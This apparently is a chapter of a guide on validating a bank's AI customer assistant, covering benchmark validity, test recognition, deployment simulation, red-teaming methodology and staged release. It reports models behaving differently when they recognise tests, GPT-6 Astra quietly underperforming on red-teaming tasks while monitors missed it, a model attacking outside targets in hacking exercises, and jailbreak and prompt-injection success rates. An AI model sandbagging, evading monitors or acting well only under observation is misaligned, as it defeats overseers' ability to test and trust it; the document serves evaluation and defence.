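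Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, models that do well on one should generally do well on the other. Rankings from safety benchmarks for the same concept often agreed only weakly. Rankings from benchmarks for different abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as closely as those from benchmarks for the same ability. In some cases, a shared format, such as multiple choice, affected agreement more than a shared subject.

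The most useful result for a bank is that the accuracy score on BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, ranks models more like reasoning tests do than like other bias tests do. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ is often the only bias test that developers report for a new commercial model. A vendor that advertises a better score may therefore have a model that reasons better but is no less biased. Weak agreement between two bias tests doesn't prove that either is bad, since they may cover different and equally valid parts of bias. But a bank can't tell from a test's name which part it covers, and Desai and colleagues treat weak agreement as a reason to look more closely.

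The same problem can arise in the bank's own test suite. The bank might test the ban on advice by counting replies that contain the word "recommend". A reply that begins "most people in your position choose" would pass, even though it gives advice. The validator can read a sample of passing replies, and can also score several versions of the assistant both by the rule and by expert judgement. If the two methods rank the versions differently, at least one isn't measuring advice.

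### Rewording and replacing the questions

Even a well-chosen question can get a different answer when it is reworded, as happened with Garcia-Lorite and Merino's question about the borrower. Bean, Kearns and colleagues therefore recommend testing variations of a question.

To measure this sensitivity, a tester asks questions in their original form, then rewords them or reorders the options or documents, and counts how many results change. Results also change at random, so the tester repeats the original questions as a control. If 24 of 300 results change after rewording but 20 change when the original is repeated, the wording accounts for little. Bean, Payne and colleagues report that two participants sent very similar messages about symptoms of a brain haemorrhage. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. For a validator, the second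 answer is a serious failure whether the wording or chance caused it, but nobody can tell which did without repeated runs of each message.

Testers replace the questions for a different reason, to detect whether the old ones have leaked into training data. A model trained on a question may reproduce the answer without having the skill being tested. Bean, Kearns and colleagues warn that reusing old test material makes this more likely. A lower score on new questions suggests a leak, unless the new questions are harder.

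Testing an early version of the assistant, built before its developers had the old cases, can help show whether a lower score on fresh cases comes from harder cases or from tuning to the old ones. Say the current version passes 98 percent of the old cases and 92 percent of the fresh ones, while the early version passes 90 and 89 percent, respectively. The fresh cases are then about 1 point harder, and the other 5 points of the current version's 6-point gap probably come from tuning. The bank should expect the pass rate with customers to be closer to 92 percent than to 98.

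The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on a model it released in September 2026, describes a related check. OpenAI tested the model with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around its refusals. An attacking model that OpenAI had kept out of training wrote half of them, so the tested model could not refuse those by relying on having seen that attacker's prompts in training.

Changing the software that connects a model to a test can affect its score more than changing the questions. *GPT-6 Astra*, by the technology company noze, reports that the model scored 63 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar environments, and 99 percent when the testers connected it through a new adapter. A vendor's score is therefore weak evidence about the bank's application when the vendor's software differs from the bank's.

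### Models that recognise a test

OpenAI compares tests in which a model reasons about how it will be graded to tests that have leaked into training. In both cases, good behaviour in the test may not carry over to use. Santos-Grueiro trained a small Llama model to behave differently when tested. The model complied fully when the prompt openly signalled a test, but not when the signal was missing.

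Recent models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, collected 746 records of chats and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. They scored each model by how often it rated a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each commercial family the newest scored highest. These models dated from 2025 and early 2026, and their successors are probably better.

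The evidence conflicts on whether recognising a test changes what a model does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises several experiments. When Abdelnabi and Salem strengthened or weakened the internal signals of test recognition, safety-related behaviour changed, but in different directions in different models. Knecht and colleagues inserted or removed remarks about being tested in the reasoning that open-weight models write out before answering, and the answers hardly changed.

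One explanation is that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained two coding models to add more type hints (harmless notes about what kind of data a program uses) when a task looked like a test. They then regenerated the reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of testing. One model still added 7 percent more type hints in test-like tasks, and the other added 65 percent more. This shows that the behaviour can persist when the reasoning doesn't mention testing, but not how common it is, because the researchers had trained the models to behave this way.

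The problem has already weakened real safety assessments. Apollo Research, an outside testing group, examined a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage. The model's reasoning mentioned being tested in 50.6 percent of samples at the highest reasoning setting and 41.1 percent at a lower one, compared with 27.7 percent for the older GPT-5.5 at that lower setting. According to OpenAI, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction, because the model mentioned being tested so often and the testing period was short.

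A test can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute gave the same model simulated hacking exercises with internet access apparently left on by accident. The model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs where the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 runs where the instructions more explicitly ruled it out. The model often considered that the targets might be fake. If it attacks only when it correctly believes they are fake, the result is much weaker evidence about how it would treat real systems, and the institute was still investigating.

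These findings make test results weaker evidence of how a model will behave in use. Researchers who can alter a model's internals have a possible remedy. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how Hua and colleagues trained a model to act differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activations so that it acted in a test as it did with real users. A bank that rents a model can't do this, but it can make its tests look more like real traffic.

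Most tests are easy to tell apart from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), an OpenAI study, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own sessions as tests or real use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9 percent of the sessions in every group of traditional tests, and 5.4 percent of real conversations. It relied largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. More realistic tests are possible. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) found that Beam, a new model, mentioned being tested about as often in most of its safety tests as in real use. The exception was the jailbreak tests, where the model sometimes remarked that the user was attempting a jailbreak. This comparison counts only what the model wrote, so how often it recognised a test without saying so could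 still differ.

The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes test cues that belong to the task from those that belong to the test environment. If real customers also ask exam-like questions, a model may mistake ordinary use for a test too, so the test remains representative. The bank needs to remove only cues from the environment, such as an account named "Test Customer". It can mix test conversations with real ones from a pilot, ask a capable model to pick out the tests, and fix whatever distinguishes them. For questions about fees, this may matter mostly because neat, complete questions, which look like tests, are also easier to answer.

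### Scores that did predict behaviour in use

Williams and colleagues built their tests from real ChatGPT conversations. They cut each one off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. An AI judge checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies was the forecast for the released model. After the release, the same judge checked real conversations with that model. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series releases between August 2025 and March 2026, all of which newer models have since overtaken. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes.

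When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction 84 percent of the time. In the categories where the researchers could compare it with OpenAI's older test of deliberately difficult prompts, the method was right 92 percent of the time and the older test 54 percent, little better than chance.

The forecasts of actual rates were also informative. Across 60 forecasts, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This somewhat overstates how well the method predicts, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, and any forecast that reflects this will correlate well. A harder test is to compare the simulation with a naive forecast that rates will not change from the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat the naive forecast in 11 of 20 categories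 but was not better on average. It won in 8 of the 11 categories where rates had changed substantially, which are the cases where a bank most needs a warning.

The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the software in the simulation and the live product. They estimate that with identical software, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold. The same judge scored the forecasts and the outcomes, so these comparisons leave out any failure that the judge can't detect.

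The realism of the simulation may also decline as models improve. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, the model's reasoning showed awareness of testing in 9.6 percent of them, compared with 0.76 percent in the original traffic from a mix of models. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, against 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. After OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had shown awareness of testing, the newer model still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags. Any validator who can read a model's reasoning can make the same check, but it misses cases where the model recognises a test without writing that down.

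Outside validators rarely have access to a developer's private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 3 on average, which is surprisingly good for data that old. Errors were about 37 times larger for failures linked to agents, such as lying about tools, than for the rest, because WildChat consists mostly of ordinary chat.

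Unlike most outsiders, the bank owns its customers' conversations, so after launch it can replay last month's traffic through a new version of the assistant before switching. In Williams and colleagues' study, forecasts from recent traffic were off by an average factor of 1.75. With an error of that size, a forecast of 0.4 failures per 1,000 conversations would leave the bank within its limit of 1 per 1,000, but with a forecast of 0.8 the true rate could be above the limit. The 21-fold miss is a reason to copy the live software exactly, including the document search.

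All of these studies measure use by what the model wrote. Companies often care more about what users then do, which they measure with A/B tests that randomly show each user either the old version or the new one. The evidence on whether test scores predict A/B results is mixed. *A/B Agent* (2026) reports that an AI judge's scores for the correctness of business strategies correlated at 0.74 with the results of live A/B tests. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, found only a weak relationship across 183 changes in an archive of experiments from the media site Upworthy, and his decision rule sent all of them to a live test.

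Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, argues that to rely on a test, a team needs to know whether past changes that improved the score also improved the outcome, not just whether the test agrees with human judges. The answer may differ by type of change. For example, even if prompts that raised the score also improved the outcome, a new foundation model that raises the score may not.

He also shows how an AI judge can make a worse version of an assistant look better. Suppose the bank's current assistant gives wrong answers in 4 percent of hard dispute cases and the judge catches 80 percent of them, so the reported error rate is 3.2 percent. A new version gives wrong answers in 5 percent of cases but writes so fluently that the judge catches only half, so its reported rate is 2.5 percent. To prevent this misleading comparison, the bank has to plant errors in replies from both versions and measure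 the judge's catch rate separately for each.

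## Red-teaming as evidence

The tests described so far sample the requests that customers are likely to make. Some people will instead try to make the assistant fail, and may send hundreds of messages until one works. In red-teaming, people or programs take that role and search for inputs that make the system fail. The US military used the term "red team" as early as the 1960s, when it modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024).

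If a red team makes the assistant promise a refund that the bank doesn't owe, the bank knows that this failure is possible, even if the assistant did well in its evaluation suite. The time, skill and money the team needed also give a rough idea of what an attacker would need.

The red team doesn't draw its inputs from the operational profile, so the bank can't use the results to estimate how often the assistant fails in use. This also means the bank can't apply the rule of three to 3,000 failed attacks.

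### Specifying a campaign

Feffer and colleagues studied six publicly reported exercises, most of them by AI companies, and found that the aim was often as broad as uncovering "harmful" behaviour. They drew up a list of questions for organisers. Before the campaign, organisers should decide which version of the system the team will attack, what the team will look for and what counts as success. They should also record who is on the team, what access and resources it has, who will see the results, and who has to fix the problems.

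The central choice is the threat model, which describes who might cause the failure, what they want and what they can do. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) explains how Microsoft's red team chooses its targets. The team starts from the possible harm and works backwards to the ways of causing it, which makes the findings more likely to matter in practice. Its threat models include ordinary users with no bad intent, such as a person in distress who confides in a chatbot. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when a user gets it by accident than when an attacker extracts it.

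For the assistant, the bank might list these failures, with severity ratings invented for illustration:

| Failure sought | What counts as success for the testers | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | A payment request reaches the test copy of the payment system | Critical |
| Another customer's data | A reply contains any part of a planted record about a fictitious customer | Critical |
| Invented refund | The assistant promises a refund or fee waiver that the documents in force don't grant | High |
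| Advice under pressure | The assistant recommends a product or a course of action after the tester insists | Medium |

The assistant can't look up accounts, so it could disclose another customer's data only if the data were in its documents or leaked from another conversation. The bank can test for both by planting a fictitious record in the documents and in a separate conversation. This puts no real customer's data at risk, and makes it clear whether a reply contains the record.

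The testers' access, skills and time should resemble those of the attackers in the threat model. An outsider who wants a refund has only the chat window and perhaps a weekend to try. The bank could also save the testers time by showing them the assistant's instructions. If they still failed, that would be stronger evidence than a failure with the chat window alone, but if they succeeded, someone would have to check whether an outsider could have done the same.

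The bank should set the success criteria before the campaign, because people may dispute them afterwards. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes such a dispute from June 2026. A hacker claimed to have jailbroken Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak. A bank would have the same argument if a tester got the assistant to write "you should get your money back" and nobody had decided whether that counts as a promise.

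### Severity, reproduction and retesting

Anthropic published a draft scale in 2026 for rating jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. It scores each jailbreak on how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many different tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily an attacker could discover it. The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may raise the level but not lower it. The same rule would protect a bank's validators from developers who want a finding downgraded.

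A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new gets level 0, whatever its other scores. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been severe in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw then. Today every scanner detects it, so the same output gets level 0. A bank could replace this first measure with the loss to a customer or to itself, in which case tricking the assistant into revealing the public fee schedule would also get level 0.

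A transcript proves that a failure happened once, but replies vary between runs, so the testers should repeat the attack. If it works in 6 of 20 runs, its success rate is probably between 12 and 54 percent, and the bank knows an attacker wouldn't need many tries. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a team that finds a harmful reply often doesn't know how likely the same prompt or a similar one is to produce another. When Microsoft's team checked an image generator for gender bias, it sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand.

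After a fix, the testers need to try new attacks as well as the old ones, for the same reason that the evaluation suite needs new cases. OpenAI did both with GPT-6 Astra, retesting it against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and then running new rounds with its latest automated attackers. Microsoft repeated the cycle of attack and repair several times for its Phi-3 models. The bank also has to rerun the ordinary evaluation suite. A fix that stops the assistant from inventing refunds by making it more cautious about the subject may also stop it from explaining refunds that customers are owed.

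### Experts, crowds and programs

Experts find problems that take subject knowledge or a long sequence of steps to uncover. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, experts had few limits on time or computing, and two of the exercises ran for six or seven months before release. Specialised answers also need expert judges, because Microsoft's team found AI judges less reliable in fields such as medicine and cybersecurity. But experts are few, and whoever picks them influences which risks they examine. An employee may also hesitate to recommend blocking the company's own product.

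Crowds bring a wider range of ideas, but in the same six exercises, crowd workers spent only 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Some kept returning to risks where harmful replies were easy to get, so harder ones may have gone untested. A bank that paid members of the public for each failure would probably collect many slightly pushy product recommendations and few serious attempts to reach another customer's data. The bank could pay more for serious failures or give the crowd more time. Feffer and colleagues found no exercise that combined a crowd with open-ended instructions and generous resources.

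Programs can make far more attempts than people. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested two Claude models with four families of automated attack, using 7,826 harmful goals and hundreds of thousands of attempts. Three AI judges reviewed every apparent success and decided by majority vote. Both models resisted most attacks. Most successes came from programs that adapted to the model's replies, while attacks that only disguised a request almost always failed. A large library of fixed attacks can therefore make a model look more resistant than it is.

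Automated red teams search for the problems their designers specified. If a classifier decides which replies are offensive, the team can find only the kinds of offence in the classifier's training data. The attacking model may also perform below its ability. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra underperformed on safety research tasks such as red-teaming and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. A bank's automated campaign may therefore find nothing because the attacking model underperformed.

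Microsoft's experience supports combining automated and manual red-teaming. By October 2024 its team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products, and the volume had made fully manual testing impractical. Its software generates variations of a prompt, runs known attacks and scores simple replies. People still choose which risks to test, invent new kinds of test and judge how a reply would affect someone in distress.

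Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that simple methods often worked as well as sophisticated ones, and that the most effective attacks usually combined weaknesses in several parts of an application. One serious finding was a well-known type of security flaw in an outdated component of a video-processing product, and it had nothing to do with the AI model. The bank's testers therefore need to attack the whole assistant, including its connections to other systems.

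Their most useful advice for the bank is about system design: developers must assume that a language model given untrusted input can produce any output and may reveal any private information it has been given. The bank should therefore keep customers' records out of the model's reach, as it does with payments, and the red team should look for ways around that barrier.

### A competition with 1.8 million attempts

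*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the design and results of a red-teaming competition that Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran with the UK AI Security Institute. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, almost 2,000 participants attacked AI agents built on 22 models from eight developers. The organisers wrote 44 scenarios with simulated tools, each with a forbidden result, such as disclosing another patient's medical records or making a prohibited purchase. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking. They competed for $171,800 in prizes, some for speed and some for the number of successes. AI judges gave quick verdicts, which participants could appeal to human experts.

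Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and over 62,000 succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly, and every forbidden behaviour occurred. On average, attacks made directly in the conversation succeeded in 5.7 percent of sessions, while attacks hidden in material the agent read, such as a web page or log file, succeeded in 27.1 percent.

The gap matters for the assistant, which reads the bank's documents and whatever customers paste into the chat. If only a few employees can edit the documents, outsiders have little chance to tamper with them. If the bank later lets the assistant read emails or web pages, the threat model changes and the earlier red-teaming campaign no longer covers it.

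The organisers then selected 4,700 of the strongest attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. With one attempt per behaviour, the models broke their rules on 20 to 60 percent of behaviours. Within 10 to 100 attempts, most models broke them on nearly every behaviour. Larger or more capable models were not reliably harder to break. Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others from the same developer, so a bank's backup model may be vulnerable to the same attacks as its main model if both come from the same vendor.

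These percentages describe models from early 2025, which much newer ones have replaced. The competition's most lasting result is that no model withstood that many attackers.

Similar contests have since become routine. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists six rounds of a related competition between late 2025 and August 2026, and describes a larger three-week contest on agents in working products. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* counts 19 public competitions and 8.5 million red-teaming conversations. It also reports how often newer models break within a single attempt. In reports from November 2026, the rate for requests about chemical weapons was 5.7 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

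### How much effort a break takes

Because a determined team usually finds some flaw, some testers report how much effort they needed. They often look for a universal jailbreak, a way around a model's safety rules that works on many requests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of the institute's tests. A government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reports that the time the institute's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. The experts still found some way to bypass every system they tested.

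The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported in May 2026 that the institute's red team had got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that experts in the institute's test of GPT-5.5 found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. Attackers who have such a jailbreak don't need to find a new one for each request.

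The effort needed to break a model also depends on which failure the red team is looking for. In a talk published as *State of Jailbreaks*, a speaker from the institute's red team said that one model took about 5 hours to break for a narrow category of biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The developer had concentrated on the first category. A bank therefore can't assume that a model that resists requests about weapons will also resist a customer who tries to get it to invent a refund.

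Other testers measure effort in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, compared four models under identical conditions. Testers broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under 300 dollars each. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated 14,000 dollars. That figure shows how far the testers looked, but not what a jailbreak would cost, because someone with a better idea might find a cheaper one.

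The cost of an attack is a useful measure for a bank, which can compare it with what the attacker would gain. Bullwinkel and colleagues borrow this reasoning from computer security, where the aim is to make an attack cost more than it is worth. An attacker would have no reason to spend 14,000 dollars to get a 30-dollar fee refunded. But if the method worked for anyone who copied it from a web forum, the first attacker's cost would hardly matter.

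### Why attack success rates are hard to compare

Many campaigns report an attack success rate, the share of attacks or goals that succeeded. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that these rates often can't support the comparisons people base on them. It likens the problem to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under the old treatment with two-year survival under the new one. A larger trial would not help, because the two figures measure different things.

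In one published comparison of two attack methods on the same model, the success rates were 89 and 31 percent. For the first method, the researchers collected 392 replies to each request and picked the most promising one, while for the second they used a single reply. An attack with a 1 percent chance of working on each try has a 98 percent chance of working at least once in 392 tries. The difference in rates therefore doesn't show which method is better.

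Chouldechova and colleagues also tested the effect of repetition alone. They took 160 requests from another study, in which an older model had complied with 31 percent on the first try and with 88 percent under the best of 17 attack methods. When they sent each unaltered request 50 times at a high randomness setting, the model complied at least once with 83 percent of them. The 83 and 88 percent figures aren't strictly comparable either, because the studies used different judges, but repetition could account for much of the attacks' apparent effectiveness.

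The bank would face this problem if it hired two testing firms. Suppose each firm tries 40 attacks on each of 50 goals, and every attack has a 2 percent chance of success. The first firm divides successes by attempts and reports about 2 percent. The second counts a goal as achieved if any of the 40 attacks worked, and reports about 55 percent (1 − 0.98^40 ≈ 0.55). The 2025 competition shows a similar difference. Its 62,000 successes are about 3.4 percent of all attempts, but the average success rate by session was 12.7 percent.

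Rates can also differ because the requests differ. Some requests labelled as harmful in published sets aren't harmful, such as a question about how adult websites' subscription model works. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten requests that were supposed to violate OpenAI's rules on political activity. One clearly did, seven were borderline and two clearly did not.

A comparison also goes wrong if the judge makes different mistakes on each system, as in Schultzberg's example of the more fluent assistant. This can happen even if the judge is equally accurate on both. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge correctly classifies 80 percent of the replies from each. For the first system, the judge catches 76 percent of successful attacks and wrongly flags 16 percent of failed ones, so the reported success rate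 averages 46 percent. For the second, it catches 90 percent and wrongly flags 30 percent, so the reported rate averages 60 percent.

Comparisons are sounder when one team uses the same goals, budget and counting rule for every system, as FAR.AI did. OpenAI compared two of its own models on the same set of cyber jailbreak tests. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. This is good evidence of progress on those attacks, but if some came from campaigns against earlier models, the comparison would favour the newer model because attackers had not yet adapted to it.

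### What an unsuccessful campaign is worth

If the bank's red team never obtains the planted record, the assistant may be secure, or the team may have been too weak to find a flaw. To judge how strong this evidence is, the bank needs to know how often such a campaign would succeed against an unsafe system and how often against a safe one. Kaur calls the difference between these two rates the campaign's discrimination.

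If the campaign would succeed against 90 percent of unsafe systems, it would fail against the other 10 percent. If it would succeed against 10 percent of safe systems, it would fail against 90 percent of them. A failed campaign is therefore nine times as likely with a safe system as with an unsafe one. Kaur expresses this in bits, each of which halves the odds that the system is unsafe:

κ = |log₂[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]|

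Here q₁ is the campaign's success rate against unsafe systems and q₀ its rate against safe ones. With rates of 0.9 and 0.1, κ is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. A bank that thought the assistant equally likely to be safe or unsafe would now put the chance that it is unsafe at 10 percent.

If the campaign succeeds equally often against weak and acceptable assistants, κ is zero and a failed campaign provides no evidence. Even with success rates of 90 percent against weak assistants and 85 percent against acceptable ones, five failed campaigns provide a total of only 2.92 bits, less than one campaign in the first example. A high success rate against weak assistants is therefore not enough. With enough tries, testers might get almost any assistant to write one clumsy sentence about a refund, so the bank needs to define success as a result that testers would seldom get from an acceptable assistant.

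A red-teaming campaign that distinguishes well between safe and unsafe systems can replace much ordinary testing. If an unsafe system fails on 1 in 1,000 prompts and a safe one on 1 in 2,000, testers would need to run about 4,400 prompts from a fixed set without a failure to get 3.17 bits of evidence. But the campaign shows whether a determined attacker is likely to succeed, while the prompts show how often the system fails on requests like them.

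Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial, even if an expert sends 100 messages and adapts each to the last reply. A second trial must start afresh, without the first team's notes, and use a different person or, if a program does the testing, a different random seed. If two teams use the same methods and overlook the same weakness, the second adds little evidence.

Effort matters because it changes the chance of success against both weak and strong assistants. Suppose experts take 6 hours on average to break a weak assistant and 60 to break a strong one, and each assistant's chance of being broken stays constant from hour to hour. The probability that a team has no success in t hours is then e^(−t/6) against the weak assistant and e^(−t/60) against the strong one. After 2 hours without success, the evidence favours the strong assistant by only 1.35 to 1, but after 20 hours it does so by 20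 to 1. A 200-hour campaign would probably break both, so success alone would hardly distinguish them. The time to first success still could, which is a reason to report hours as well as the outcome.

The bank needs estimates of the success rates to use any of these formulas. For q₁, Kaur recommends a positive control, a reference system known to have the weakness. The bank could build a copy of the assistant with its filters off and the fictitious record within reach, then have teams attack it without knowing which version they have. If 9 of 10 teams succeeded, the estimate would be 90 percent, but with so few teams the true rate could be as low as 61 percent. At that rate, and with q₀ at 10 percent, a failed campaign would favour a safe assistant by only about 2.3 to 1, or 1.2 bits. A planted weakness may also be easier to find than a natural one.

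The rate for safe systems is harder to measure, because the bank would need an assistant it already knew to be safe. Kaur suggests assuming a high value, which gives a cautious figure for discrimination. If the model can recognise a test and behaves better during one, the control will overstate how well the campaign finds real weaknesses. Kaur offers the figures of 90 and 10 percent as illustrations, not as measurements of any real campaign.

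### The charge of "security theater"

Feffer and colleagues argue that presenting red-teaming as an answer to every risk comes close to "security theater", which reassures regulators and the public without making anyone much safer. All six exercises they studied found problematic behaviour, and none led to a decision not to release the model. Companies published specific examples of harmful behaviour in only half the cases, and they never published the full cost of the exercise. They often gave few details of their fixes, so outsiders couldn't tell whether they had worked.

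Feffer and colleagues object mainly that nobody can interpret a red-teaming campaign whose aim, team and effort are unknown. They do not reject red-teaming itself, since in every case it uncovered harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Their evidence comes from a small number of exercises up to 2023 and from what companies chose to publish. Releasing a model after repairs can also be reasonable.

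Reporting how much effort the red team made answers part of that complaint. "Our red team found no serious problems" could mean that the assistant's own developers spent an afternoon testing it. The bank could instead report that two outside testers each spent 40 hours in the chat window, that neither obtained the planted record, and that 9 of 10 comparable teams had found it in the weakened copy. A reader could then judge how much weight to give the result, and could object that the attackers in question have more time or better tools.

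Reporting how much effort a red-teaming campaign took doesn't help if the campaign looked for the wrong failure. For example, eighty careful hours spent on the planted record provide no evidence about whether the system invents refunds. Feffer and colleagues therefore want reports to name the important risks that the team knowingly left untested.

The result also goes out of date as attackers share methods and get better tools. Once someone publishes a method that took experts 40 hours to find, others can copy it in minutes. The bank should date the result and repeat the campaign when the vendor changes the model, the assistant gains access to new data or tools, or a relevant new attack becomes public.

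## What observation in use adds

Before launch, the bank can only estimate what customers will ask. After launch, it has their real conversations, including kinds that no tester thought of, but customers can lose money when the assistant is wrong. Staged release limits the damage while the bank collects this evidence, because the bank gives the assistant more freedom only when the results so far justify it.

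### From shadow running to sampling

In the first stage, shadow running, the assistant drafts a reply to each real question, but the customer sees only an employee's answer. Validators compare the two. The comparison also reveals how often employees are wrong, which the bank should know before it sets a standard for the assistant. Breeden (2025) reports in *Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management* that call-centre studies have found human agents give wrong information surprisingly often. However, shadow running is a poor test of long conversations, because the customer's second message responds to the employee's answer and not to the draft. It also can't show what customers would have done with the assistant's answer.

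In the second stage, the assistant's reply goes out only after an employee approves it. At five minutes per conversation, approving all 50,000 a month would take about 26 full-time employees, so the bank has to start with a small share of its customers. In the third stage, replies go straight to the customer and an employee reads every conversation soon afterwards. In the last stage, employees read only a sample.

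Suppose the bank opens the third stage to 6 percent of customers, or about 100 conversations a day, and the assistant gives a wrong answer in 1 conversation in 100. Reviewers who caught every error would typically find the first one within a day or two, and the bank could stop after harming a handful of people. If the bank had launched to everyone, about 500 customers a month would have received a wrong answer.

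### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is using staged release for AI systems that prescribe medicine. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive state rules so that a company can try out a product under supervision. In October, Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that the state had approved a Nolla Health system that writes initial prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review.

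ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's description of the stages. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review and approve every prescription before the patient gets it. In the second stage, for up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the third, a physician reviews 10 percent of prescriptions each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the system passes to a human. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95 percent agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

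If no errors were recorded, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the error rate at about 3 percent after 100 patients and 0.6 percent after 500. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the company's chief medical adviser describes the second stage as the next 500 or so patients, which would bring the total to about 600 and lower the second bound to 0.5 percent.

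These bounds assume that the physicians catch every error. Suppose each catches 60 percent. If the two physicians in the first stage miss errors independently, together they catch 84 percent, and the bound after 100 patients is about 3.6 percent. With one physician reviewing each of the next 400, the bound after 500 is about 0.9 percent. Both bounds could be higher still, because two physicians looking at the same photographs may well miss the same errors.

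The company can also advance with five disagreements among the first 100 patients, which would meet the 95 percent target but leave an upper bound of about 10 percent on the disagreement rate. Some of those disagreements would be matters of taste, since two good physicians may choose different creams. The other target, no serious adverse events, is a weak test of such a low-risk treatment. If 1 patient in 1,000 had a serious reaction, there would still be a 90 percent chance of seeing none in the first 100 patients.

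According to KSL, the company had tested more than 10,000 cases before the pilot. 100 patients add little to that number, but they are valuable because they are real patients, who may photograph themselves in bad light or leave things out of the questionnaire.

In Utah's earlier pilot, an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says that physicians review the AI's output in real time for the first 250 patients and afterwards for the next 1,000. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. Counting cases where only a second physician agreed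 raises the figure to 97 percent.

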